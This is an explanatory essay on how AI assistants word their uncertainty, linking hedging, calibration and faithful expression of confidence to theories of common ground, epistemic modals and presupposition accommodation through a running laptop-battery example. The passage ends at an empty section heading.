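# How AI assistants express uncertainty, and what it does to users' beliefs and to common ground

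## Hedges, common ground and calibration

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which are built on large language models, express varying degrees of certainty when they answer questions about symptoms, contracts and broken appliances. "It's the battery" and "It might be the battery" give the same diagnosis, but the first sounds more certain. Linguists and philosophers have studied this kind of wording in human conversation since the early 1970s. Machine-learning researchers began studying it in earnest around 2022, asking whether a model's wording matches the reliability of its answers. The two groups use different vocabularies for overlapping ideas, and one small example can introduce most of both vocabularies.

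A user asks an assistant why a laptop shuts down without warning. The assistant answers, "It's probably the battery. The recall might cover it."

A hedge is an expression that presents a claim with less than full commitment, such as "probably", "might", "I think" or "apparently". Hedges that suggest how likely something is, such as "likely" or "almost certain", are probability words. A declarative sentence with no hedge, such as "It's the battery", is a bare assertion. Many qualifiers, such as "frankly", are not hedges. "Frankly, it's the battery" is blunter than the bare assertion but expresses the same commitment.

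*Hedged testimony* (van Elswyk) gives a fairly exact sense to the idea that a hedge expresses less than full commitment. A speaker who uses a bare declarative signals that they know what they are telling you, and a hedge cancels that signal. Part of the evidence is what a speaker can comfortably add. "It's probably the battery, but I don't know that it is" is an ordinary remark, while "It's the battery, but I don't know that it is" sounds close to contradictory. "It's probably the battery, and I know that it is" leaves the listener wondering why the speaker said "probably". *Hedged Assertion* (Benton and van Elswyk) uses pairs like these to argue that knowledge is the standard a speaker backs away from by hedging. Other philosophers set the standard at reasonable belief or at certainty. Hedges also differ in strength. "Might" commits a speaker to less than "probably" does, because whatever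 is probably so is possibly so, but not the reverse.

### Weak commitment and blurred content

Suppose the assistant then says of the laptop's processor, "It's sort of slow." Here the hedge makes the claim itself vaguer, because "sort of" doesn't specify how slow the processor is, but the assistant is still fully committed to the claim.

The term "hedge" originally referred to expressions that make a category fuzzier or sharper, such as "sort of". The linguist Lakoff (1973) studied them in *Hedges*, where he questioned the assumption that sentences are simply true or false. It makes sense to call a penguin "sort of a bird", but not a raven. The term soon spread to phrases like "I think", and researchers had to distinguish the two uses. Markkanen and Schröder, in *Hedging*, trace one such attempt to Prince, Frader and Bosk, who studied how physicians talk to one another. When a doctor says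 "His feet were sort of blue", "sort of" is what they called an approximator, which changes what would make the sentence true. In "I think his feet were blue", "I think" is a shield, which changes only the doctor's commitment to the claim, so the feet still have to be blue for the report to be right.

The linguist Skelton objected that this division describes sentences in the abstract but not how people use them. The objection has some merit, since "It's sort of the battery" could mean that the fault lies in the battery's connector or that the speaker is backing away from the claim. But the division is hard to do without when measuring confidence. A technician can open the laptop and find out whether the battery was at fault, and so whether "probably" was well placed, but no inspection will establish whether a processor is "sort of slow". Benton and van Elswyk accordingly keep the word "hedge"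 for expressions that weaken commitment, and that narrower sense is the useful one for assistants.

Whether "probably" is a hedge depends on the question. When a user asks why their laptop shuts down and the assistant says "probably the battery", the answer is "the battery", and "probably" marks how firmly the assistant offers it. If the charger is at fault, the diagnosis was wrong. If the user instead asks which part probably fails first in laptops of that age, "probably" is part of the content. The answer is then an unhedged statement about likelihoods, and one faulty charger would not refute it. *How To Do Things With Modals* (Mandelkern, 2018) begins with a related point from Wittgenstein, that someone who says it might be raining is making a hesitant assertion about the weather rather than reporting their own hesitancy.

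People also hedge for reasons that have little to do with doubt. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) collects several from the linguistics literature. "You might have misunderstood this paragraph" can be a polite way to tell someone that they did. Speakers hedge more with managers and teachers than with equals, and they hedge to limit the damage if they turn out to be wrong. A listener who knows these habits can allow for them. An assistant has learned its wording from human text and later training, so its "probably" may reflect either a polite convention or an unreliable answer.

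### Credence and calibration

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. A user who thinks there is a 70% chance that their laptop's battery is faulty has a credence of 0.7 that it is. Opening the laptop can show whether the battery is faulty, but not whether 0.7 was the right credence. We can only check credences over many claims, by comparing them with how often the claims are true. Confidence is calibrated when it matches accuracy. In Ulmer and colleagues' example, 45 of every 100 claims held at 0.45 should be true. An assistant that attaches "70%" to a hundred diagnoses and gets about seventy right is well calibrated at that level, even though about thirty are wrong.

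Calibration is harder to score for verbal hedges, because someone must first assign a probability to a word like "probably". Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, argue that no single number is adequate, because people interpret a hedge as a fuzzy range. Numerical estimates are also less exact than they look, since a speaker who gives a 65% chance of rain has usually rounded.

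Calibration compares confidence with the facts. One can also compare an assistant's wording with the model's own confidence. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) calls this faithful calibration, to distinguish it from factual calibration; a plainer name is faithful expression. Whether an answer is faithful doesn't depend on whether it is correct. If a model is 95% confident that the battery is the problem and answers "It's almost certainly the battery", the wording is faithful even if the charger turns out to be at fault. If the model is only 60% confident and answers "It's definitely the battery", the wording is unfaithful even if the diagnosis is right, because it gives the user an exaggerated idea of the model's confidence.

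### Common ground, and going along with a claim

Conversation also builds common ground, which is what the parties can take for granted with each other. Roughly, it consists of what they all accept, accept that they all accept, and so on. People can hold the same information without it being common ground. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024), Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then separately sends Barney the same message. Both men now know about her visit, but neither can mention it to the other as old news. They lack a view that takes in both of them and their beliefs together, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a similar case. In the same way, a user may already suspect the battery before typing a word, but the suspicion enters the common ground only once it comes up in the conversation.

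In lecture notes, Stephenson (2009) distinguishes the common ground, which is a set of propositions, from the context set, which is the set of possible worlds compatible with those propositions. When the user first describes the problem, the context set includes worlds with a dying battery, worlds with a bad charger and worlds with a clogged fan. If the assistant says "It's the battery", it proposes discarding all but the first kind, and the user can accept or decline. "It's probably the battery" cannot work in quite the same way, because it leaves open the possibility of a bad charger, and semanticists disagree about what it does instead. The assistant uses "might" to hedge whether the recall covers the battery, but takes for granted that there is a recall.

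The word "accept" in the definition of common ground is broader than "believe". Stalnaker's *Common Ground* (2002) starts from the simpler idea that common ground is common belief, then rejects it as too narrow. To accept a proposition, in Stalnaker's sense, is "to treat it as true for some reason". Believing it is the simplest reason, but there are others. A court presumes innocence for the sake of fairness. A planner assumes that a bridge will be closed in order to work out a detour. At a cocktail party, Alice refers to "the man drinking a martini", and Bob, who knows that the glass holds Perrier, can let the description pass because he knows whom she means.

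The laptop user can also accept a claim without believing it. Suppose they suspect the charger and have a credence of only 0.3 that the battery is bad, but reply, "OK, say it's the battery. How do I replace it?" The conversation then proceeds on the assumption that the battery is bad, although the user's belief has not changed. Conversely, a user who is fully convinced by the answer may still ask, "What else could it be?", which keeps the charger in the context set even though they no longer take it seriously. Acceptance also differs from credence in kind. Accepting a claim means temporarily setting aside the possibility that it is false, whereas having a credence of 0.6 in it means giving that possibility a weight of 0.4.

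A transcript is therefore a poor guide to what a user believes, because it shows what the user and the assistant treat as settled, and the two can differ. To learn what the user believes, one has to ask them or observe what they do, such as whether they spend their own money on a new battery.

All this theory is about people. The Stanford entry describes some accounts on which common ground consists of mental states and others on which it consists of commitments that the parties have toward each other. It is disputed whether a language model can have either, but a user can certainly treat something as settled between themselves and an assistant.

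### From the model's confidence to the common ground

The laptop answer passes through five stages. The model has some intrinsic confidence that the battery is to blame, and its wording expresses a stated confidence. The user forms an impression of how sure the assistant is, called the perceived confidence, and then a belief of their own. Finally, something may be added to the common ground. In a good case, the model is 60% confident and writes "probably". The user takes it to be about 60% sure and, knowing nothing else about the matter, becomes about 60% confident too. Both then treat the battery as the first thing to check, with the charger still a possibility. Any one of these stages can go wrong while the others work.

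Intrinsic confidence is a measured quantity, and the term does not imply that the model feels unsure. Researchers estimate it from the probabilities that the model assigns to candidate words, from its internal activity, or from repeated sampling. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, use repeated sampling. They ask the model the same question twenty more times and count the answers that contradict the original one. If the original answer was that the battery is at fault, and eight of the twenty new answers give a different cause, the confidence is 1 − 8/20, or 0.6. Researchers can also ask the model for a percentage. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that this percentage is not interchangeable with word probabilities, because it is closer to a readiness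 to commit to the answer than to an estimate that the answer is correct. A figure for intrinsic confidence therefore means little unless one knows how the researchers obtained it. Whatever the method, the figure may not match the model's accuracy. If nineteen of the twenty new answers say the battery is at fault, but the model is right only six times in ten on questions like this one, "It's almost certainly the battery" is a faithful report of the model's confidence, and a user who reads it correctly and believes it will be as overconfident as the model.

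At the next stage, the wording can misrepresent the model's confidence. Yona and colleagues distinguish two ways this happens. One is a lack of hedging, as when the model is 60% confident and answers "It's the battery." The other is unnecessary hedging, as when all twenty new answers agree but the user reads that it "might" be the battery. Both errors can occur even when the user interprets the wording correctly.

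A user can also misread a hedge that matches the model's confidence. For example, a model that is 60% confident might write "probably", and the user might take that to mean 85%, perhaps because the rest of the answer reads like a technician's report. Studies do not all define this stage in the same way. Yona and colleagues define the decisiveness of a claim as the probability that a reader would give to its being true, judging by the response alone. Terranova and colleagues asked people how likely the model appears to consider its answer correct. These two measures can differ because a user can be sure that the assistant is confident and still think it is wrong.

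Users may correctly perceive how confident an assistant is and still believe its claim more or less strongly than that. Drawing on work in cognitive science, Ulmer and colleagues write that understanding a claim is separate from believing or doubting it, and that listeners weigh how reliable the source is and how plausible the content is. A user who correctly hears 60% may still end up at 95% because they think computers don't guess, or at 10% because they distrust everything a chatbot writes. Such a difference is not always a failure. Someone who is told that the battery is probably the problem, but who replaced it last week, can reasonably come away with a credence of 0.1.

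Finally, the user and the assistant can lose common ground even when the user believes the stated probability. For example, the assistant says there is a 60% chance that the battery is at fault, and the user believes this and asks where to buy a replacement. The assistant lists three shops. A few messages later they are comparing prices, and neither has mentioned the charger again. This is fine if the user is deliberately planning for the most likely case. But if the user still thinks the charger might be the cause while the assistant's replies treat the battery as the established cause, the two are working from different assumptions. Stalnaker calls such a context defective, and points out that the parties may not notice.

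A model's error in wording and a user's error in interpretation can also cancel out. Suppose a model is 85% confident but writes only "probably", and a user who reads hedges as expressing more confidence than they do takes this to mean 85%. Comparing the model's confidence with the user's belief would reveal no error. If the model were retrained to write "very likely", which is the more faithful wording, the same user would take it to mean 95%.

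## How "might" and "probably" update the common ground

In Stalnaker's model of conversation, an accepted assertion removes from the context set every possibility in which it is false. For example, "It's the battery" removes every possibility in which something else is the cause. Rudin (2022), in *Asserting Epistemic Modals*, writes this as an intersection. If C is the context set and p is the set of possibilities in which the assertion is true, the new context set is C ∩ p.

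Rudin's version of the model also gives a listener grounds to reject an assertion outright if the resulting context set contains nothing compatible with what the listener knows. A user who tested the battery this morning and found it healthy has such grounds. Merely suspecting the charger isn't enough, and a user in that position would do better to ask, "Are you sure?"

"It might be overheating" is harder to fit in, because it isn't obvious which possibilities it should discard. If it described the speaker's own knowledge, it would discard the possibilities in which the speaker knows that the laptop isn't overheating. Rudin explains why most semanticists have given up on combining that idea with Stalnaker's rule. Andrea says, "Paul might have been at the party last night," and Bertrand answers, "No way, he was in Barbados." Bertrand is clearly telling Andrea about Paul, but if she had described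 only her own knowledge, he would be telling her that she knew Paul wasn't there.

"Might" also doesn't seem to describe what everyone present knows between them. In an example of Mandelkern's, someone in a large group asks where John is, and you have seen a light on in his office. You can say, "He might be in his office," even if you suspect that the group would find he isn't there if it pooled its knowledge. Nor does "might" seem to describe the current common ground, because people arguing about what might be true already know what they currently take for granted. They are arguing about what they should take for granted. Daniel Rothschild, whom Mandelkern quotes, makes the more general point that there seems to be no proposition that a person accepts exactly when they do not rule out p.

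Mandelkern observes that a speaker who says "might p" is ordinarily proposing to keep p open and to make it common ground that p is open. This makes sense of the quarrel about Paul, since Andrea wants to leave a possibility open and Bertrand wants to close it. The theories below try to explain how saying "might p" has this effect.

### "Might" as a test

In *Defaults in Update Semantics*, Veltman treats the meaning of a sentence as the change it makes to the information state of anyone who accepts it, and gives up the idea that every sentence expresses a proposition. An ordinary sentence changes the state by intersection, keeping only the possibilities in which the sentence is true. "Might p" tests whether any possibilities would survive adding p to the state. If some would, the state stays as it was. If none would, the result is the empty set, which means that nobody in that state can accept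 the sentence without first giving something up. Veltman adds that it would be nonsense to speak of the worlds in which "might p" is true, since whether p might be true depends on what someone knows and not on the world alone.

Unlike intersections, tests make the order of sentences matter. When somebody knocks at the door, a speaker can say "Maybe it's John" and then "It's Mary," but can't sensibly repeat "Maybe it's John" after that. On Veltman's rule, the state passes the test before "It's Mary" is added and fails it afterwards.

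The rule does not cover how people change their minds. If a user has ruled out overheating and the assistant says that it might be overheating after all, the test returns the empty set. Veltman acknowledges that the theory identifies when a listener would have to revise their beliefs, but leaves how they would do so to another theory.

A deeper worry is that a successful test changes nothing, so it is unclear why anyone would say "might". Suppose a user is trying to decide whether the battery or the charger is at fault. Their beliefs don't rule out overheating, but they haven't considered it. "It might be overheating" is useful to them, even though their state passes the test and stays the same.

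Willer (2013), in *Dynamics of Epistemic Modality*, addresses this by distinguishing a mere possibility, which is compatible with someone's evidence, from a live one, which they also take seriously in their inquiry. Formally, an information state becomes a set of sets of possibilities, where each inner set is one way of settling which possibilities matter. The user's state might contain {battery, charger} and {battery, charger, overheating}, which leaves open whether overheating matters. "It might be overheating" applies Veltman's test to each inner set and removes {battery, charger}, which fails it. Overheating is now live, and the user should rule it out before settling on the battery.

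This also explains how a "might" can unsettle an answer that someone had already accepted. A zoo visitor sees a striped, horse-like animal and concludes that it is a zebra. Once they take seriously the possibility that it is a disguised mule, the stripes are no longer enough to support that conclusion. David Lewis had described a similar effect, in which a remark changes which possibilities count.

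Disputes need no special treatment on this view. Mary has lost her keys, and Alex says they might be in the car. She replies that they can't be, because she still had them when she came in. Willer points out that she would have rejected "They are in the car" for the same reason, that she can't consistently add it to what she knows. Her knowledge explains why she objects but isn't part of the meaning of what Alex said.

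Others have changed the test. In *There is Something about Might*, Dekker (2009) asks whether some further update of the common ground would support the possibility. One claimed advantage of this version is that it makes sense of questions such as "Might it be overheating?"

### "Might" as a claim about where the conversation is going

Mandelkern keeps Stalnaker's rule and argues that "might" sentences express a proposition it can apply to. On his theory, prospective contextualism, "It might be overheating" means that overheating will be compatible with the common ground after the parties have accepted or rejected that remark.

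Suppose that the user and the assistant accept it. By Stalnaker's rule, its content joins the common ground, so it is now common ground that the common ground leaves overheating open. It remains to show that the common ground really does leave overheating open. Accepting a claim doesn't usually make it true, but here it does, for the following reason:

1. At least one possibility fits everything in the common ground, provided that at least one party's assumptions are consistent. Call it v.
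2. Since v fits everything the parties have jointly accepted, the common ground in v leaves overheating open. So there is a possibility u, in which the laptop overheats, that fits the common ground in v.
3. Because common ground includes what the parties accept that they accept, and so on, whatever can be reached in two such steps can also be reached in one. So u fits the actual common ground, and overheating is open.

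If the parties instead reject the remark, so that its negation becomes common ground, a parallel argument shows that they have ruled out overheating. That argument needs the further assumption that when people accept something, they regard it as true. Accepting "It must be overheating" makes overheating part of the common ground, while rejecting it leaves open that the cause is something else.

Mandelkern argues that a speaker can make a proposal about the conversation by predicting how it will turn out. This can seem perverse, since the listener is free to refuse and the speaker may not know whether the prediction is true. Mandelkern replies that people use predictions this way all the time. For example, Mark, who has the authority to give John chores, tells him, "This afternoon, you will be cleaning the rabbit cage." Mark describes the future in order to bring it about, and he doesn't need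 to know that John will obey. Mandelkern suggests that such a speaker must be entitled to do what they are trying to do, but need not already know that what they say is true.

Some cases are still awkward for the prospective reading. Ann says that the keys might be in the car, and Bill immediately shows her that they are in the kitchen. She can defend herself with "I only said they *might* be in the car," but on the prospective reading what she said was false, because Bill's evidence ruled out the possibility. Mandelkern offers two explanations of her defense. Ann may be retreating to a weaker reading, about what was open when she spoke, or she may be pointing out how little she had proposed. A stranger case involves a pill that will, in ten seconds, leave Ann and Mark unsure whether they are on Mars. It will soon be compatible with their common ground that they are on Mars, yet Ann can't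 truly say, "We might be on Mars." Mandelkern is unsure what to say about this case. The paper concludes only that Stalnaker's framework can accommodate the way people use "might", whether or not this is the right theory of it.

The main advantage of treating "might" as a test is that one rule covers every assertion. In later work, Stalnaker gave sentences with "might" a separate rule, under which the speaker proposes a new common ground that makes the sentence true. Mandelkern objects that people mix the two kinds of sentence. In "Either it's the charger or it might be the battery", the first half needs the ordinary rule and the second needs the special one. Tests have trouble with "must", however. If the parties have not settled on a cause, "It must be the battery" fails the corresponding test and returns the empty set, when it should inform them that it's the battery. Defenders can handle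 this, but only by adding a repair procedure.

Rudin gets a single rule by changing what assertion does. A speaker presents their own knowledge as having a certain property, and proposes changing the context as little as possible so that the context has it too. With "It's the battery", the property is containing only battery possibilities, so the context shrinks as Stalnaker said. With "It might be overheating", the property is containing at least one overheating possibility, and the result is Veltman's test. "Might" can therefore mean what it first seemed to mean, "compatible with what I know". Bertrand's "No way" also makes sense, because he is refusing to give the context a property that his own knowledge lacks. This is perhaps the neatest proposal, since it explains the disagreement without giving "might" a strange meaning or a special rule.

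Sbardolini (2020), in *Why 'Might'?*, uses a coordination game to explain why a language would have a word like "might". Shiv and Logan want to spend the weekend together, in a café if it rains and at the beach if it's sunny. Suppose there is a chance γ that they think differently about the weather, and that when they agree, they both expect rain with probability δ. Both then expect rain with probability δ(1 − γ), and the café is the best choice for each of them if that exceeds one half. With δ at 0.8, they can tolerate a 37% chance of thinking differently. Sbardolini argues that "might" lets people act together without certainty by revealing their uncertainty. "Perhaps it will be raining. Let's stay in" sounds natural, while "Perhaps it will be raining. Let's go out" does not. Likewise, "It might be the battery, so let's test that first" gives a user and an assistant a next step even if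 neither believes that the battery is at fault.

### "Probably" and sets of probabilities

A plain context set can't represent "probably" because it lists the open possibilities without giving them weights. Yalcin's *Context Probabilism* adds the weights. The obvious way to do this, with a single probability measure that divides a total of 1 among the open possibilities, would build far too much into the common ground. It would commit the user and the assistant to an exact probability for every open question, including ones neither has mentioned. For each question, they would also have to take for granted either that the answer is likely to be yes or that it isn't.

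Yalcin therefore models the common ground as a set of probability measures. If the parties have agreed on very little, the set is large and its members differ widely. "Probably p" keeps only the measures that give p a probability above one half. "Might p" checks whether each measure leaves p open at all.

Suppose that three measures remain for the laptop:

| Measure | Battery | Overheating | Other | After "Probably the battery" | Battery, with overheating excluded |
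|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | stays | 0.86 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | goes | – |
| C | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.20 | stays | 0.73 |

"It's probably the battery" discards B and keeps A and C. Both A and C allow for overheating and for something else, so every cause remains possible. But the parties now treat the battery as more likely than not to be the cause.

The user then checks the temperature log, which is normal, and both parties rule out overheating. In A, the remaining probability is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, and the battery's share is 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. In C, the share is 0.55/0.75, or about 0.73. The battery has become more likely although nobody has said anything more about it.

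An unhedged "It's the battery" would have had a much larger effect. It would have raised the probability that the battery is the cause to 1 in all three measures, including B, which had favored overheating, and ruled out every other cause.

The last two calculations rely on a choice that Yalcin leaves partly open. His main rule keeps the measures that already accept a sentence and discards the others. Both A and C give overheating some probability, so neither accepts "It isn't overheating", and the rule would leave no measures. The figures of 0.86 and 0.73 come from an alternative rule that adjusts measures to the new information instead of discarding them.

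Under the alternative rule, order matters. If the user had excluded overheating first, B would have given the battery 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, and would have remained after "It's probably the battery". That seems reasonable, because the same words are more informative while overheating is still a serious possibility. But the rule also permits "It's probably the battery. It's not the battery," which sounds terrible and which filtering blocks. Yalcin suggests filtering by default and adjusting the measures only when filtering would leave none. With just A and C, this doesn't separate the good sequence from the bad one, because both need the adjustment. With a larger set of measures, some of which give overheating no probability, filtering could handle the temperature log without adjustment, and only the bad sequence would need it.

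Lassiter's *Bayes nets and the dynamics of probabilistic language* gives a counterexample to treating "probably" as a filter. A fair coin decides between two urns. Urn A holds 10 red balls and 5 blue, and urn B holds 5 red and 10 blue. Someone draws a ball from the chosen urn, and a person who knows which urn it was says, "The ball is probably red." A listener should conclude that it was urn A, and that the probability of red is 2/3. But the listener already knew that the coin was fair, so every measure they had gave red a probability of ½ × 2/3 + ½ × 1/3, which is one half. The filter keeps only measures that give red a probability above one half, so it discards them all.

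Lassiter's remedy is to model a listener's information as a network of causes, in which the coin determines the urn and the urn determines the chance of red. "Probably red" then has the same effect as "The coin came up heads" and tells the listener something about the speaker's evidence. Lassiter criticizes models of individual belief and doesn't object to Yalcin's model of common ground, but that model may have the same problem. If it is common ground between two people that the coin was fair, the filter empties their common ground as well. Adjusting the measures doesn't help, because a measure that gives red a probability of exactly one half fails the "probably" test under either rule.

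Speakers also combine hedges, as in "It might be that it's probably the battery." Moss (2015), in *On the semantics and pragmatics of epistemic vocabulary*, shows that such combinations are meaningful. For example, Liem's father Eric has noted Liem's shirt on 800 days, and it was green on 500 of them. His friend Madeleine has noted it on only 8 days, and it was green on 5. Both have a credence of 0.625 that he is wearing green today. Yet Eric can say that it's definitely likely, whereas "It might be probable" suits Madeleine better. The outer hedge reflects how much evidence the speaker has and how easily new evidence would change the speaker's mind.

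In Willer's theory, a string of nested "might"s and "must"s is equivalent to the innermost one. Willer defends this by arguing that nesting has no interesting effect in general, but Moss's examples make that hard to accept. Yalcin's rules have the same problem. They test each measure separately, so "It might be probable" keeps exactly the measures that "It's probable" keeps. Yalcin had earlier suggested that nested hedges involve an unspoken shift to a different body of information. Moss replies that no one can assess this suggestion until it is developed into a theory.

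### Does a hedge change the content or the force?

On all of these accounts, "probably" is part of what the parties accept. An older tradition held that a hedge changes a claim's force (how firmly the speaker puts it forward) but not its content. On that view, "It's probably the battery" has the same content as "It's the battery" but is a weaker speech act.

But hedges also appear where there is no speech act for them to weaken. A speaker who says "If it's probably the battery, order a new one" or asks "Is it probably the battery?" hasn't asserted, even weakly, that it's the battery. Treating "probably" as ambiguous, with one meaning that contributes to content and another that weakens force, would require a second meaning for "might", "likely", "I think" and the other hedges too. Willer's "might" also lacks truth conditions, but the objection doesn't apply to it because his rules specify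 its effect under "not" and "and", and he treats believing as a relation to an update.

Van Elswyk argues in *Hedging in discourse* that word meanings can't fully explain hedging either, because the same sentence hedges in one conversation and not in another. His positional theory places hedging at the level of the conversation. Speakers signal their epistemic position, or how they stand toward what they are saying. By default they signal knowledge, and a hedge replaces that signal with a weaker one while still giving the same answer as the unhedged sentence.

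Three conditions have to hold. The expression must indicate a position weaker than knowledge. It must itself signal someone's position on the claim in question. And that claim, without the hedge, must connect the sentence to the conversation so far, typically by answering a question.

The test relies on the familiar clash between asserting something outright and saying you don't know it, but puts "I don't know" first. Asked "What's making it shut down?", an assistant can reply, "I don't know, but it's probably the battery." If the question is "What's *probably* making it shut down?", the same reply sounds as bad as "I don't know, but it's the battery", because "probably" is now part of the answer. Putting "I don't know" first makes the test clearer because the phrase always refers back to the question, whereas if the speaker ends with "but I don't know that", it can be unclear what "that"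 refers to.

The test gives some less expected results. In "I think it might be the battery", "I think" and "might" normally combine into a single hedge rather than reporting the speaker's thoughts about a possibility. Van Elswyk judges that "must" does not hedge at all, though he notes that linguists disagree about its strength. A hedge also need not be about the speaker. "I don't know, but the repair shop said it's the battery" is fine because attributing the claim to the shop suspends the signal that the speaker knows it. An assistant can therefore hedge by writing "According to the support forum, it's the battery", without using a probability word or expressing any doubt of its own.

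Other explanations fit this evidence less well. "I don't know, but it might be the battery" is more helpful than "I don't know." This counts against the view that hedging is conspicuously unhelpful and that listeners infer the speaker's uncertainty from that, since hedging should then seem uncooperative. Sarah Murray proposes that expressions such as "I think", when added in passing, weaken an assertion either to a claim of possibility or to no claim at all. Van Elswyk objects that this proposal, if extended to other hedges, cannot account for "probably", which is stronger than either option.

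Van Elswyk says that the theory can be read as an account of force that places force in the conversation rather than the sentence, though he prefers to do without the notion of force. Either way, the signal affects how responsible the speaker is for the claim. Benton and van Elswyk propose that this responsibility increases with the strength of the position the speaker represents themselves as having. On this view, an assistant that says "probably" and turns out to be wrong is less responsible for the error than one that made a bare assertion.

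The positional theory is compatible with most accounts of what "probably" means, including Yalcin's. Van Elswyk explains why a user can answer "It's probably the battery" with "No, it's the charger," which disputes the diagnosis rather than the odds. On Yalcin's account, if the user says "OK" instead, the parties take for granted only that the battery is more likely than not to be the cause, and other causes stay open. But in hedging, the assistant has also presented "the battery" as the answer to the user's question, and the two can easily carry on as if they had accepted that answer without the hedge.

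### How far to trust the speaker

These theories describe what happens to the common ground once the parties accept a claim. They don't cover whether a listener should accept it or what the listener should believe afterwards. Yalcin notes that what people actually end up believing depends on trust and authority, which he places outside linguistic pragmatics.

The rule gives little guidance even to a listener who fully accepts "It's probably the battery." As Lassiter observes, learning that a probability is above one half does not tell anyone what it should be. A user who ends up at 0.51 and one who ends up at 0.99 have both followed the rule, and the numbers people attach to "probably" have to be found by experiment. In the urn example, "probably red" supports a credence of exactly 2/3, but only because the listener knows what is in each urn and knows that the speaker saw which one it was.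 A user seldom has comparable information about an assistant, such as what its "probably" is based on or how often diagnoses worded that way turn out to be right.

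## Accommodation: how unstated assumptions become shared

When an assistant says, "It's probably the battery. The recall might cover it," and the user answers "OK," the user has accepted that there is a recall, though the assistant never stated this and neither hedge applies to it. That assumption entered the common ground through accommodation, in which listeners adjust their assumptions, often without noticing, so that what they have just heard is acceptable.

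Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, named accommodation and explained it by comparing conversation to baseball. In Lewis's broad sense, the score of a baseball game includes the inning, strikes, balls and outs as well as the runs, and it determines which moves are correct. A batter who walks to first base after three balls breaks the rules, which require four, and the count stays at three. Conversations also have a score, which includes what the parties presuppose and which possibilities they treat as relevant, but this score tends to change so that whatever people say counts as correct. Roughly, if a remark is true or otherwise acceptable only when some component of the score has a value in a certain range, and the component lacks such a value just before the remark, it takes one when the remark is made, provided certain further conditions hold.

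The further conditions depend on the component. For presuppositions, the main one is that nobody objects. For the name of a ship, the circumstances have to be right for a naming, and if they are, the words "I hereby name this ship the *Generalissimo Stalin*" give the ship that name. Accommodation can't bring about a recall in this way, though it can create a shared assumption that there is one. Roberts, in *Accommodation in a language game*, quotes a similar remark by Richmond Thomason that acting as if we don't have a flat tire won't repair the flat.

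Presuppositions quickly become shared assumptions. Lewis gives the example "All Fred's children are asleep, and Fred has children", which is an odd opening remark because the first half already establishes that Fred has children. "The recall might cover it, and there is a recall" is odd in the same way, which suggests that "might" doesn't prevent the existence of the recall from becoming a shared assumption.

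### Why "might" doesn't weaken "the recall"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) illustrates the pattern with "It's the knave that stole the tarts." Anyone who says this is committed to there being a knave and to the knave having done something illegal. Adding "maybe" or "probably" to the front removes the second commitment but not the first. Negating the sentence or turning it into a question has the same effect. Linguists say that presuppositions, like the first commitment here, "project," and Lauri Karttunen called words like "perhaps" holes because presuppositions pass through them.

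Irene Heim's theory of context change helps explain why. On this theory, nobody can add "The recall covers it" to a context set unless every possibility in the set includes a recall. Suppose that three possibilities are open to the user:

1. There is a recall, and it covers the laptop.
2. There is a recall, but it excludes the laptop.
3. There is no recall.

On Veltman's account, "The recall might cover it" tests whether any possibility would survive adding "The recall covers it". The test can't start until accommodation removes the third possibility, that there is no recall, because the addition is undefined there. The test then succeeds and, as usual, leaves the set unchanged. So this cautious-sounding sentence changes the context set only by ruling out there being no recall.

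A hedge can therefore be well calibrated while the sentence around it takes something false for granted. Suppose an assistant writes "The recall might cover it" to a hundred users, and everyone takes "might" to mean about 30%. In thirty cases the recall covers the laptop, in fifty it excludes that model, and in twenty there has been no recall. The hedge is perfectly calibrated, but the assistant assumed a recall all hundred times and was wrong in twenty.

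The score can even hide the problem. Bertrand Russell held that a sentence about a nonexistent thing, such as the present king of France, is false, but P. F. Strawson held that it is neither true nor false. A researcher who follows Strawson might drop the twenty cases as impossible to score. The recall would then cover 30 of the remaining 80 laptops, or 37.5%, and the assistant would look slightly underconfident.

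Listeners can sometimes interpret a hedge as applying to a presupposition. "Maybe Betty is trying to give up drinking" normally conveys that Betty used to drink, but it can also mean that maybe she used to drink and is trying to stop. Linguists call the second reading local accommodation. Listeners generally prefer the first, and studies of how quickly people process the two readings support this, but nobody really knows why, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Context can force the local reading. In one of Roberts's examples, a speaker says that as far as she knows Mary has no kids, but that she can't remember for sure, and adds, "Maybe she only has one kid?" The word "only" would ordinarily commit her to the claim that Mary has a kid, but here it doesn't. An assistant can more easily hedge the presupposition explicitly, by writing "There may be a recall, and it might cover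 this laptop."

Conditionals are less predictable than "might". "If Theo is a scuba diver, he will bring his wet suit" suggests only that Theo has a wet suit if he dives. "If Theo is in a generous mood, he will bring his wet suit" suggests that he has one regardless. Azin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals*, asked 120 people to rate how likely the presupposed fact was in 90 such sentences, and found that they drew on both probability and pragmatic cues. So after "If it's a 2022 model, the recall covers it", a user has to judge whether the recall's existence depends on the model year. Most would probably conclude that there is a recall and that the model year determines which cars it covers.

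Presuppositions can also remove an earlier hedge. An assistant might say "It's probably the battery" and, a few messages later, "Now that you know it's the battery, you can order a new one." People can only know what is true, so the second sentence presupposes that the battery is at fault. If the user doesn't object, the diagnosis enters the common ground without the "probably."

Sometimes the listener has to apply a condition from one sentence to the next. In another of Roberts's examples, a speaker says how bad Edna will feel if she forgets to fill the birdfeeder, then adds, "The birds will get hungry." The added sentence contains no "if", but listeners understand that the birds will get hungry only if Edna forgets. An assistant might similarly write, "If the recall covers it, you'll pay nothing. The new battery will arrive in a week." A user who doesn't apply the condition to the second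 sentence will expect a battery whether or not the recall applies.

### Mentioning remote possibilities

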